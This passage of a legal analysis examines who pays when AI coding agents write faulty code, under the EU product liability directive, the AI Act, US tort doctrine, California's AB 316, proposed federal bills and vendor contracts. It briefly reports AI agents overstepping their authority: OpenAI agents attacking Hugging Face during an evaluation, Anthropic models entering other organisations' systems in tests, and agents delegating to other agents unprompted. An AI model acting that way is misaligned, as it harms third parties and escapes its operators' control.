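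Article 9 applies only to the parties in the case. If Marta sues X alone, the article gives her no right to the session logs that Y holds, although national law might. She can ask for them if she also sues Y and has a plausible claim against Y.

The court presumes that the program was defective if X fails to disclose what it should, or if the program broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage. It also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use, and the recitals give the example of an exploding glass bottle. Heating that stays off in a frost might qualify as such a malfunction, though W would reply that the away mode was supposed to turn it off.

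Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. In technically complex cases, the court also presumes a defect, or its link to the damage, if a claimant who faces excessive difficulties shows that it is likely. Marta would not have to explain how an AI system works to benefit from this presumption. X could try to rebut any of these presumptions. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the directive's ban on national rules that are stricter or more lenient.

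These rules greatly reduce the need to trace authorship. Marta can win against X without knowing that an agent wrote the frost protection, or which vendor supplied the agent. The presumptions help her less against Y, because she would still have to connect Y to the faulty part.

X might argue that nobody could have found the fault. This "development risk" defence works only if even the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. It is not enough that X's reviewers missed it, and a test that disconnected the sensor would have found it. The unpredictability of coding agents would not help X either, because the defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the fault, not on whether anyone could have predicted that an agent would write it. Freeman and colleagues list nine countries that are keeping the defence, including Germany and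 the Netherlands, but Finland's draft leaves it out.

### One company pays first

If X and Y are both liable, Article 12 makes them jointly and severally liable, so Marta can collect the full €40,000 from X. X then has a right of recourse, meaning it can recover part of that sum from Y. Article 14 confirms this right but leaves the details, including how to divide the loss, to national law. If a national court assigned 40% of the loss to Y, X could recover €16,000. If Y had gone bankrupt, X would bear the whole loss and Marta would still be paid in full.

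As an exception, X has no recourse against the maker of a defective software component if the maker was a small enterprise when it launched the component and X waived recourse in their contract. A small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in annual turnover or assets, counting the companies it is linked to. The largest AI vendors are far too big to qualify, but a start-up that sells an agent built on one of their models might.

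Freeman and colleagues found that the German and Slovak drafts left this exception out. Germany said existing contract law already made it unnecessary, which suggests that the German drafters thought companies could agree to such waivers anyway, perhaps even in favour of large vendors. The directive doesn't expressly forbid waivers that favour large vendors, so a vendor's contract with X may determine who finally bears the loss.

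However, Article 15 bars companies from using contracts to limit or exclude their liability to an injured person such as Marta, and the recitals rule out national caps on the amount. Article 13 prevents X from paying less because a third party contributed to the damage, for example by hacking into the program through a security flaw. But the court may reduce Marta's compensation if she was at fault herself, for example by neglecting to install an update that would have prevented the damage.

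The unauthorised Cline release would be difficult to classify under these rules. Cline could argue that it never placed version 2.3.0 on the market, because somebody else uploaded it with a stolen token. The recitals support a defence for manufacturers whose product left the production process against their will. A claimant would reply that Cline had left the token working after a warning. But that weakness was in Cline's publishing system, not in the product its users had installed, so Cline probably has the better argument.

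### Component or tool

Y's liability depends mainly on whether what it supplied to X counts as a component of X's product, which the directive does not clearly answer. A ready-made frost protection module would be a component, but a text editor would not be a component of what X typed in it. A coding agent resembles the editor because it is not in the finished program, but it also resembles the module's maker because it wrote part of that program.

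The definition of a component is broad enough to include the agent's code, since it covers "any item, whether tangible or intangible" that is integrated into a product or connected with it. X authorised the integration, as Article 8 requires. Under the recitals, any manufacturer involved in production should be open to a claim if what it supplied was defective. Y could object that its agent wrote the code to X's order, but this doesn't distinguish Y from an ordinary supplier. Article 11 has a defence for component makers who followed the main manufacturer's instructions, so the drafters clearly expected some components to be made to order.

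Y's strongest argument comes from the recitals, which exclude information, including "the mere source code of software", from the definition of a product. Y could say that its agent delivered text, and that X turned the text into software by building and selling it. The EU's Court of Justice made a similar distinction under the old directive in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours, when the correct time was minutes, and the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

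The comparison with the newspaper is weak, though, because a reader has to decide to follow advice, while code runs without anyone considering whether it is right. A component also may not need to be a product. The recitals provide for claims against some component makers "where the component itself is a product", which implies that some components are not.

Even as a tool, the agent would be software, and therefore itself a product. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) takes this view of agents in general, and treats a company that develops an AI agent or sells one under its own brand as a manufacturer. Marta could then claim that a defective agent caused the flood. The directive doesn't limit claims to a product's users, and X's failure to catch the mistake would not reduce Y's liability under Article 13. But she would have to show that the agent fell short of the safety the public can expect, and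 one bad piece of code might not prove that. People know that coding agents make mistakes, and Y could argue that they expect a developer to test the result. A court might also find the connection between the agent and the burst pipe too remote.

Januschewsky's commentary fits the tool reading better. In one of its examples, a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT does not become a manufacturer and remains liable for mistakes in the letters under the ordinary rules. Little other published commentary seems to address whether the vendor would share liability for software that somebody else sells.

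Whether Y's agent counts as a tool or a component may depend on how it worked. If X's engineers directed it line by line and rewrote much of its output, "tool" is the more natural description. If X typed one sentence and shipped the result, the agent did what a subcontractor would have done, and the component reading seems stronger. An agent that stays connected to the finished program is easier to classify. If the heating needed Y's agent to adjust its schedule every night, the agent would be a "related service", meaning a digital service without which the product can't perform one of its functions. The directive expressly counts related services as components.

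Y would also have the instruction defence, for which X's prompt would be important evidence. If X had told the agent to ignore sensor failures, Y could blame that instruction. If X had not mentioned sensor failures, a court would have to decide whether an omission counts as an instruction. Y may have the only complete record of what X typed, and it has a reason to produce it when it helps Y's case.

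For the next few years, timing may affect which directive applies. Under the tool reading, the product is the agent, and an agent that was on the market before 9 December 2026 might still fall under the 1985 directive. Under the component reading, code that the same agent writes in 2027 would be a new component. Vendors update their agents so often that courts may also have to decide when an update creates a new product. The Court of Justice will probably have to settle these questions, but only after a suitable case reaches it, which usually takes years.

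### Losses outside the directive

Only people, not companies, can claim compensation, and only for injury, damage to property, or destroyed or corrupted data. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. The claim also covers financial losses that result from these harms, such as Marta's rent while her home dries out.

Pure economic loss, meaning lost money that doesn't follow from an injury or from damage to property, is not enough by itself. Nor is a breach of privacy or discrimination. The rules for work-related losses are stricter for data than for objects:

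| Loss | Covered? |
| --- | --- |
| Furniture in a private home | Yes |
| A laptop used for both work and games | Yes |
| A machine used only for work | No |
| Family photos that the owner can't restore for free | Yes |
| Files used partly for work | No |
| The hotel guests' second payments | No |
| The defective program itself | No |

The Swedish committee describes losses from missing or corrupted data as a kind of pure economic loss that the new law will cover. The law will not cover other pure economic loss, so it excludes many of the harms that faulty business software is likely to cause. The guests could still claim their money back from the hotel under contract law, which the directive leaves in place.

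The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a faulty library would not be liable to Marta, but X would be if it built the library into its program. X would then have no recourse against the volunteer under the directive. The supply becomes commercial if the supplier charges a price or collects personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility. A volunteer who used a paid coding agent to write the library would keep the exemption, but the agent would still be a commercial product.

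### Could the Moonwell borrowers claim?

The Moonwell borrowers could not use the new directive, because the faulty price went live in February 2026. The 1985 directive is little help to them, since it covers only injury and damage to private property, and its application to software was disputed.

If the same thing happened in 2027, a borrower in the EU could argue some parts of the claim well. Moonwell earns fees, so its software looks commercial even if the code is open. A lending program that values a $2,200 token at $1.12 is hard to defend as safe. The manufacturer would be harder to identify, because a contributor submitted the change, token holders approved it, and the protocol is a set of programs, not obviously a company. Borrowers who had voted for the change might also receive less compensation because they were partly at fault.

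The claim would most likely fail because the borrowers' loss was almost certainly pure economic loss. The seized tokens still existed, undamaged, but belonged to somebody else. A borrower could argue that the false price was "corrupted data", but the blockchain recorded the transfers accurately, and traders and other businesses used the price professionally.

For the same reason, the court would not decide whether Claude had supplied a component. Even clear proof that Claude wrote the faulty line would not give the borrowers a claim against Anthropic under this directive. They would need to rely on national laws, which vary considerably in how they treat lost money.

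### Article 25 of the AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has its own rules for products that pass through several companies, but they assign regulatory duties rather than compensation. Under Article 25, a company takes over the provider's duties for a high-risk AI system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. If company W used company X's AI scheduling assistant to rank job applicants, W would become the provider.

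X would then stop being the provider of that system, but would have to cooperate with W and give it the necessary information and technical access. X would not have this duty if it had clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each company that supplies it with AI systems, tools, services, components or processes, setting out the information and help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of most free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose AI models are not. If W's provider duties covered software that Y's agent had helped to write, W would have good reason to use that agreement to demand Y's records.

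The list names tools separately from components, whereas the liability directive mentions only components. Y could argue that EU lawmakers would have named tools in the directive if they had meant to include them. This argument gives the tool reading some support, but it would not be decisive because the two laws have different aims.

Article 25 is part of the high-risk rules that the EU has postponed until at least December 2027. The EU's 2026 amendments also tied the definition of a safety component to the provider's stated purpose for the system, which may leave fewer systems in the high-risk category. Once the duties apply, breaking them could indirectly help an injured person, because a court would presume that a product was defective if the company ignored a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm in question.

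### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission had also proposed the AI Liability Directive, a second law that covered claims based on fault. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. National law would still have decided which losses counted. The hotel's guests might have found it easier to prove a claim against the agent's vendor, but only in a country that allowed fault-based claims for lost money.

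The Commission withdrew the proposed directive in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) connects the withdrawal to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive. Commissioner Jozef Síkela emphasised a different reason in the European Parliament on 22 October 2026. According to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026), he said that the Commission had supported the directive but national governments were reluctant, and that no agreement was likely soon. He added that the AI Act and the new product liability rules already covered some of the same issues.

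The debate split the centrist parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive to be reinstated. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people would expect the manufacturer to pay. Arba Kokalari of the Swedish centre-right replied that the Greens and Socialists were living on a different planet. She argued that the AI Act was already a full rulebook and that European developers were falling behind American and Chinese ones.

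The new product liability directive already treats software makers much like charger makers when their products injure someone or burn down a house, so the charger comparison is weaker than it sounds. But Kokalari's answer doesn't address compensation. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, has pointed out that a fine punishes a company without compensating its victims. He also argues that fault and causation remain hard to prove, particularly when an AI system acts autonomously.

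Van Sparrentak wants a new law to cover the testing and development of AI as well. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how recent incidents have drawn attention to harm that happens before commercial release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so OpenAI could argue that it had not yet placed the product on the market. Hugging Face could not claim under the directive in any case, because it is a company. The case for new legislation is stronger for harm before release than for harm from consumer products already on sale.

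The disagreement doesn't strictly follow party lines. Axel Voss, a German conservative, proposed an international inspection system that would include liability requirements. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's technology policy, has maintained that the AI Act is enough to address the risks from autonomous agents, and the Commission still defends the withdrawal.

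## United States liability law

The United States has no equivalent of the EU directive. Tort law governs compensation for wrongs outside contract. State courts have mostly developed it case by case, so the result can depend on which state the victim sues in. A victim of faulty software can try to show that a company was careless, that it sold a defective product, or that it is liable for an agent's acts.

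Suppose Marta's flooded home is in the United States, and she lost $40,000 worth of furniture and carpets. As before, company X sold the heating program, vendor Y's agent wrote the faulty frost protection, and vendor Z's agent wrote the phone screens, which work.

### Proving that a vendor was careless

To win a negligence claim, Marta has to prove that a company owed her a duty to take care, that it failed to do so, that the failure caused the damage, and that the law compensates that kind of damage. The failure must be a but-for cause of the damage, and the damage must be of a foreseeable kind.

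She has to prove all this separately for each company. The case against X is fairly simple, because a careful seller of heating software would have disconnected a sensor to see what happened. The case against Y needs an extra step, because Marta has to show both that Y's agent wrote the faulty code and that some failure by Y, such as skipping a test that careful vendors run, led the agent to write it. The faulty code alone doesn't prove that Y was negligent, since even a careful vendor's agent will write some bad code.

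The law professor Ryan Calo similarly says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that claimants would have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is hard while norms for AI safety are still forming. He doubts that courts would impose strict liability, which applies however careful a company was, if they consider AI socially useful. Courts impose it for some dangerous activities, such as blasting, but one factor they weigh is the activity's value to the community.

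Anat Lior, another law professor, is more optimistic about proof. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the car's data. This inference works well when there is one car and one maker. Heating that stays off in a frost also suggests that somebody was careless, but it gives a court no reason to blame Y rather than Z.

### Whether software is a product

In a product liability claim, Marta has to prove a defect rather than carelessness. American law recognises three kinds of defect: manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings. Manufacturers are strictly liable for the first kind, where one item departs from its design, like a bottle with a hairline crack. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) explains that most courts judge a design by weighing its risks against its benefits, and a warning by whether it was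 reasonable. Both tests are close to negligence, so these claims may not be much easier for Marta to prove than a negligence claim.

A coding agent's occasional bad edit is somewhat like the cracked bottle, since most of the output is fine. But every customer gets the same model, so Y could argue that its agent was as designed. Marta would then have to challenge the design, perhaps by pointing to a rival agent that tests for missing sensor data. If she sued several vendors, she would need to prove that each vendor's agent was defective and connect each defect to the flood.

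The plaintiff must first persuade the court that what harmed her is a product. Courts have traditionally separated physical goods from services and ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), people became severely ill after relying on a mushroom guide, but a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished the guide from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products. Code seems closer to a chart, since it runs without a reader's judgement.

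The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, treats mass-marketed software as a good and custom software as a service. Sharkey would stop asking whether a product is physical and ask instead whether its mass production exposes many people to harm. Some courts are moving in this direction. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court let a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer proceed. But Bexis (2025), a product liability blogger, noted that no court had yet decided who was liable in the chatbot cases.

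A coding agent fits both of the *Restatement*'s categories, product and service. Y sells the same agent to everyone, so the agent looks like a product. The frost protection code it wrote for X was made to order, which looks like a service, but the code looks more like a product once X puts it in a program and sells thousands of copies. Marta could therefore plausibly bring product claims against X for the program and against Y for the agent. The hotel's booking code would be harder to classify as a product because the hotel was its only user.

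### Components that somebody else chose

Under the component-parts doctrine, a supplier is liable if its component was itself defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into a product's design and the integration made the product defective. It isn't liable just because someone built its sound component into a dangerous product.

Z would not be liable under this rule. Y would fall under the first exception if a court accepted its agent's code as a component. The second exception matters more for faults like the hotel's $1,800 deposit, where one agent correctly changed prices to cents and another correctly assumed dollars, so neither piece was defective alone. Coding agents do a lot of integration, because they read the surrounding code and fit their own work to it. A supplier that sent an engineer to do this would clearly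 be participating, but it is much less clear whether a vendor participates when its software does it at a customer's request.

Sharkey argues that an AI company may also have to guard against what others add later. She relies on *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), in which the Supreme Court held that manufacturers could have a duty to warn about equipment they had supplied without the asbestos parts that later made it dangerous. The case supports her argument less than it first appears to, because it was a maritime case that state courts need not follow, and the duty applied to equipment that required the dangerous part. X's program, by contrast, didn't require the installer W to add an "away" mode.

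Srinivasan sees a more basic problem in the doctrine's assumption that somebody selected the parts in advance. If a coordinating agent chooses other companies' agents while it works, a court has to decide whether its developer "assembled" a product whose parts the developer never specified.

### Liability for an agent's acts

An employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. If this doctrine, *respondeat superior*, applied to software, Marta would no longer need to find a careless decision inside Y.

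An employer's vicarious liability probably doesn't extend to harms caused by AI agents. In law an agent is a person or organisation that acts on another's behalf, and the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* excludes computer programs. It is also unclear who would count as the employer, because the vendor built the agent and can change how it behaves, but the customer gave it the task. With several vendors, a claimant would have to show who had authority over each agent when it went wrong. Srinivasan argues that the chain of authority breaks when one company's agent hands work to another's without a person's approval.

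A vendor, though, is a company and can be its customer's agent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley claims that Workday's screening software discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability when he applied for more than a hundred jobs. Workday replied that the employers made the hiring decisions. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco let the main claims proceed. She reasoned that employers had allegedly delegated the task of rejecting applicants to Workday, and that federal discrimination laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents.

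In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed the age claims to go ahead on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated, and Mobley still has to prove that Workday acted as the employers' agent.

The case is less useful to Marta than commentary on AI agents might suggest. Mobley needed to call Workday an agent because the discrimination statutes apply to employers. Under ordinary tort law, companies are already liable for their own wrongs, so Marta would still have to prove that Y did something wrong, even if Y were called an agent of X. The ruling would matter more to a job applicant who was ranked by one vendor's software and interviewed by another's. The applicant could argue that both vendors were the employer's agents, but would have to show that the employer delegated part of the decision to each vendor and that each vendor's part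 contributed to the rejection.

### Lost money alone

Marta lost furniture, but the hotel's guests, who paid twice, lost only money. They would face the economic loss rule, which often prevents a victim from using tort law to recover pure economic loss.

One form of the rule applies to buyers. If a defective product damages only itself or fails to meet the buyer's expectations, the buyer usually has to rely on the contract. The Supreme Court adopted this form for maritime cases in *East River Steamship Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), and most states have a version of it. It would probably apply if the hotel sued a vendor over the cost of repairing its booking code.

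Another form of the rule applies to strangers. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, thousands of residents moved out temporarily, and local businesses lost customers. The California Supreme Court held in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) that the businesses could not recover this lost income through negligence claims. The guests would have much the same problem if they sued the coding agent's vendor.

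There are exceptions, notably for fraud. California also allows some claims where the parties have a special relationship. In *J'Aire Corp. v. Gregory* (1979), the court let a restaurant sue a contractor over business lost because of slow work on the restaurant's building, although the two had no contract. A guest could cite that case, but the contractor knew which restaurant it was affecting, while the vendor had probably never heard of the guest.

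Moonwell's borrowers would probably meet the same obstacle in an American court as under the EU directive, because the seized tokens changed hands undamaged.

### How states divide the bill

Suppose Marta also slipped on the wet floor, and a jury awards her $40,000 for the furniture and $20,000 for pain. It assigns 60% of the fault to Y, 30% to X and 10% to W. Y then goes bankrupt. What she collects depends on whether the state uses joint and several liability, several liability or a mixture:

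| State | Rule for ordinary negligence claims | Marta collects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Massachusetts | Each defendant owes the whole loss | $60,000 |
| California | Each owes the whole financial loss, but only its own share of the award for pain | $48,000 |
| Texas | A defendant owes the whole loss only if it bears more than 50% of the fault | $24,000 |
| Florida | Each defendant owes only its own share | $24,000 |

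In California, X and W are each liable for the full $40,000. For the pain, X owes $6,000 and W owes $2,000, and nobody pays Y's share. California counts the furniture as a financial loss when dividing liability, but the economic loss rule doesn't bar the claim because the furniture was damaged property. Under stricter state rules, each company in a single defective product's chain of supply can owe all the damages, including those for pain.

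If X had gone bankrupt instead of Y, Marta would collect the whole $60,000 in Texas, because Y is over the 50% threshold, but only $42,000 in Florida.

Florida juries can also assign fault to a company that nobody sued. X could therefore reduce the damages it owes by blaming a vendor that has closed down or is outside the court's jurisdiction. Marta would, in effect, have to defend the absent vendor's conduct to protect her compensation.

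### When one of three agents did it

The jury in that example knew who had done what. Suppose instead that agents from Y, Z and a third vendor, V, all edited the frost protection. A squash merge combined their commits, the session logs are gone, and an engineer can show only that one of the three introduced the fault. If each is equally likely to have done so, the probability for each is one in three. Marta would normally lose against all three vendors, because she has to show that a particular vendor was more likely than not involved.

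The California Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Summers v. Tice* (1948). Two hunters fired at a quail in Charles Summers's direction, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it came from. The court held that both hunters had been negligent and that each had to prove he was not responsible. Since neither could, both were liable for the whole injury.

Both hunters in *Summers* had fired carelessly towards the plaintiff. Here, only one of the three vendors' agents made the mistake, and the other two vendors may have done nothing wrong. Marta could use *Summers* only if she proved that all three vendors had been careless in a way that could have caused the flood, for example by releasing agents that they knew often ignored sensor failures. She would also normally have to sue all three. *Summers* would therefore help her only in narrow circumstances, and the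 evidence she would need about the vendors would already prove most of a negligence case.

*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) involved many more possible culprits. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone prescribed to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell later developed tumours. About 200 companies had made the drug, and after so many years she could not identify which one had supplied her mother. The California Supreme Court let her sue makers that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it had not made the DES her mother took.

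This worked because DES was essentially the same drug whoever made it, so a company with 20% of the market had probably caused about 20% of the injuries. Coding agents differ by vendor, version and task, and it isn't obvious what the "market" would be. Suppose Marta used each agent's share of the commits to X's program: 60% for Y, 30% for Z and 10% for V. V would owe $4,000 for the furniture. But if V's agent were ten times as likely as the others to introduce such a fault in a commit, its expected share would be:

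*10 × 10 / (60 × 1 + 30 × 1 + 10 × 10) = 100/190, or about 53%*

V would then owe about $21,000. A court could presumably make a better estimate from these error rates than from market share, but it would be guessing if it didn't know them.

Several states reject market-share liability even for DES. New York's highest court rejected it for handguns in *Hamilton v. Beretta U.S.A. Corp.* (2001), partly because guns are not identical and a maker's market share need not match the risk it created. The same reasoning would apply to agents. *Sindell* would fit best if many vendors' agents copied an identical fault into thousands of websites, because the agents would then be interchangeable.

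*Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), an older decision, may fit better than either. A patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder, and the California Supreme Court let his suit proceed against the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of him and required them to explain what had happened. Vendors also have information that the victim lacks, and a similar rule would give them a reason to produce their logs. But courts have mostly confined *Ybarra* to medical cases, where the defendants had taken responsibility for an unconscious patient. Vendors that never dealt with Marta would have a good argument against extending it to them.

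### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. Under this section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

Under this law, neither X nor Y could escape liability merely by pointing out that Y's agent chose the faulty code without instructions. Marta would still have to prove negligence, a defect or some other basis for her claim, because the law doesn't itself make either company liable.

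AB 316 also preserves other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Y could still deny that its agent had touched the frost protection. It could blame Z's agent, so long as it was arguing that Z was responsible. It could also argue that nobody could have foreseen such a strange mistake. That argument is close to saying that the AI acted on its own, and courts will have to decide how to distinguish the two.

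The law has no formula for dividing a loss among vendors, so the ordinary California rules apply. It doesn't require anyone to keep logs, and it doesn't relax the burden of proof when logs are missing. If one of three agents introduced the fault and nobody knows which, no vendor may argue in its defense that the AI acted autonomously, but each may still demand proof that its own agent introduced the fault.

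### A presumption against the coordinator

Srinivasan argued in June 2026 that laws such as AB 316 assume a single AI system with an identifiable developer, deployer and user. She writes that when three companies' systems interact, AB 316 does not specify which company loses the autonomy defence.

That criticism seems slightly misplaced. The text covers any defendant who developed, modified or used the AI, which could easily include all three companies. Tort law has also long dealt with harms caused by several wrongdoers. Her argument is stronger on the word "used". If Y's agent hires Z's agent without telling anyone, it's unclear whether Y, Y's customer, or both have used Z's agent. The usual rules for several wrongdoers also don't help a claimant who can't prove which companies took part.

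Besides proposing handoff logs, she suggests three ways for legislators to allocate liability when agents combine without a person's authorisation. They could adopt joint and several liability, divide the loss in proportion to fault, or have courts presume that the coordinating agent's developer is primarily responsible unless it proves otherwise.

The presumption is the most novel of these. It would give Marta a defendant even if she knew nothing about the other agents, and would give that defendant a reason to keep records of where things went wrong. The coordinator's developer is also the company most able to limit which agents the coordinator may hire. The presumption is less fair if a customer chose the agents, or if a supplier hid a fault that no coordinator could have noticed. The developer would have to be able to rebut it in those cases, but not so easily that Marta is again left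 without a defendant.

It would also miss many ordinary cases. At the hotel, people chose both the coding agent and the reviewing agent, and neither agent was in charge of the other. Y, Z and V might have worked on X's code one after another, with no coordinator.

### Federal proposals and the gap in current law

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, also argues that existing liability law works better than new rules.

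Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, objects that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". If a human employee breaks into a competitor's computer for their employer's benefit, the victim can sue the employee and perhaps the employer. If an AI agent does it, the victim has no employee to sue and must show some failure by the vendor or deployer, both of which may have taken reasonable care. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, proposes three changes so that companies would answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also sees gaps in the law, especially for model developers.

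The gap is clearest in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, which generally requires intent. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) asks whether a company could face liability under it when an agent acts alone. The paper followed OpenAI's disclosure of the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's disclosure that its models had got into three organisations' systems during security tests.

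Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026 to change this. A Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes its main provisions:

- An operator would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss.
- A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking, and knew or should have known that its agent was capable of it.
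- The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases against both.

The bill's test for developers resembles negligence. That would be a significant change, because the current hacking law expressly bars civil claims for negligently designed software. The hacking law also lets victims recover some purely financial losses, so the bill could help people whom the economic loss rule would otherwise stop. It wouldn't help the hotel's guests, because charging someone twice isn't hacking. The reported provisions also don't divide a loss between two developers. As for the bill's prospects, Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's call for new AI rules put him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

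Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October. Her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, calls it a discussion draft, which members circulate before formally introducing a bill. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. This comes much closer to meeting Weil's objection than the Hawley–Murphy bill does. Marta would not need to identify a careless decision by Y, but she would presumably still have to show that Y's agent was involved.

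The AI LEAD Act, an earlier Senate bill that Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin proposed in 2025, would classify AI systems as products. Bexis lists the bill's four grounds for suing developers: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous defect. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) adds that a deployer could ask to be dismissed from a case if the developer was available and solvent. This is a sensible way to direct the claim to the developer when there is only one. If there were three developers and one was bankrupt, a court would have to decide whether the deployer could still be dismissed.

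The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has drafted a broader model bill that would make developers of the most advanced AI models strictly liable. Victims would have six years from discovering an injury to sue, and their existing claims would remain available. The bill would also void contracts that force others to cover a developer's liability.

Courts may answer some of these questions before legislators do. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The case could help settle whether a developer should have foreseen a hack that nobody asked its agents to carry out. But all the agents came from OpenAI, so the court will not need to divide blame between vendors.

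## Contracts and insurance

Contracts often determine who ultimately bears the loss after the law has determined who owes the victim. A deployer usually accepts the vendor's standard terms for a coding agent, which leave the deployer with almost all of a large loss. The deployer may then turn to its insurer, which may have stopped covering losses that involve AI.

### What vendors promise

A liability cap is the most that one party can owe the other. An indemnity is a promise to pay if an outsider sues the other party.

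Businesses that use Claude Code accept Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. The table uses the May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement. *OpenAI Business Terms*, ConductAtlas' archive record of the January 2026 version, shows the same cap. GitHub's general terms, in force since April 2026, apply to Copilot users without a separate business agreement.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | GitHub (general terms) |
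| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liability cap | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Payments in the 12 months before the event, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | No figure, but no liability for lost profits, lost data or indirect losses |
| Promise that output is correct | None | None | None |
| Indemnity for the customer | Intellectual property claims only | Intellectual property claims only | None; the user indemnifies GitHub |
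| Who must check output | Customer, who decides where a person should review it | Customer | User, who must review, test and validate it |

Anthropic's cap also applies to claims for negligence and strict product liability, so a customer can't avoid it by suing in tort. The terms don't specify whether the 12 months end with the mistake, the loss or the claim. If they end with the claim, a customer that cancelled its subscription more than a year before claiming might recover nothing.

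The indemnities would not help the hotel, because its guests' complaint isn't about copied code. Even in a copyright dispute, they may not cover work by two vendors' agents. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), the indemnity doesn't apply if the output was modified or used with products from elsewhere. Read literally, this excludes nearly all code that a second vendor's agent has edited, and probably most other code too. Anthropic's exclusion is narrower, because it applies only to the extent that the claim arises from the change or combination. If Claude copied somebody's code and Copilot only re-indented it, Anthropic would probably still have to pay.

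GitHub offers better copyright terms to companies that buy Copilot for their staff, indemnifying them if they have switched on a filter that detects suggestions matching existing code. GitHub's *Defense of third-party claims added for volume licensing customers* (2025) extended this protection to preview features, without the usual cap. OpenAI gives no indemnity for features it is still testing.

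GitHub Copilot's older business terms, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *GitHub Copilot Product Terms*, left customers with "all responsibility" for their code, including Copilot's suggestions. According to GitHub's *Customer Terms*, a newer document replaced those terms for licences bought on or after 5 March 2026.

OpenAI has since added a clause about agents, which ConductAtlas dates to 30 September 2026. It covers Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, and "related agentic features", which may include Codex. Customers are responsible for what these agents do and must set appropriate limits and review the agents' actions. If the clause applied to the hotel's agent and Tom had five minutes for each pull request, OpenAI could argue that the hotel had not provided the oversight it agreed to.

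### Recovering $70,000 of a $1,000,000 loss

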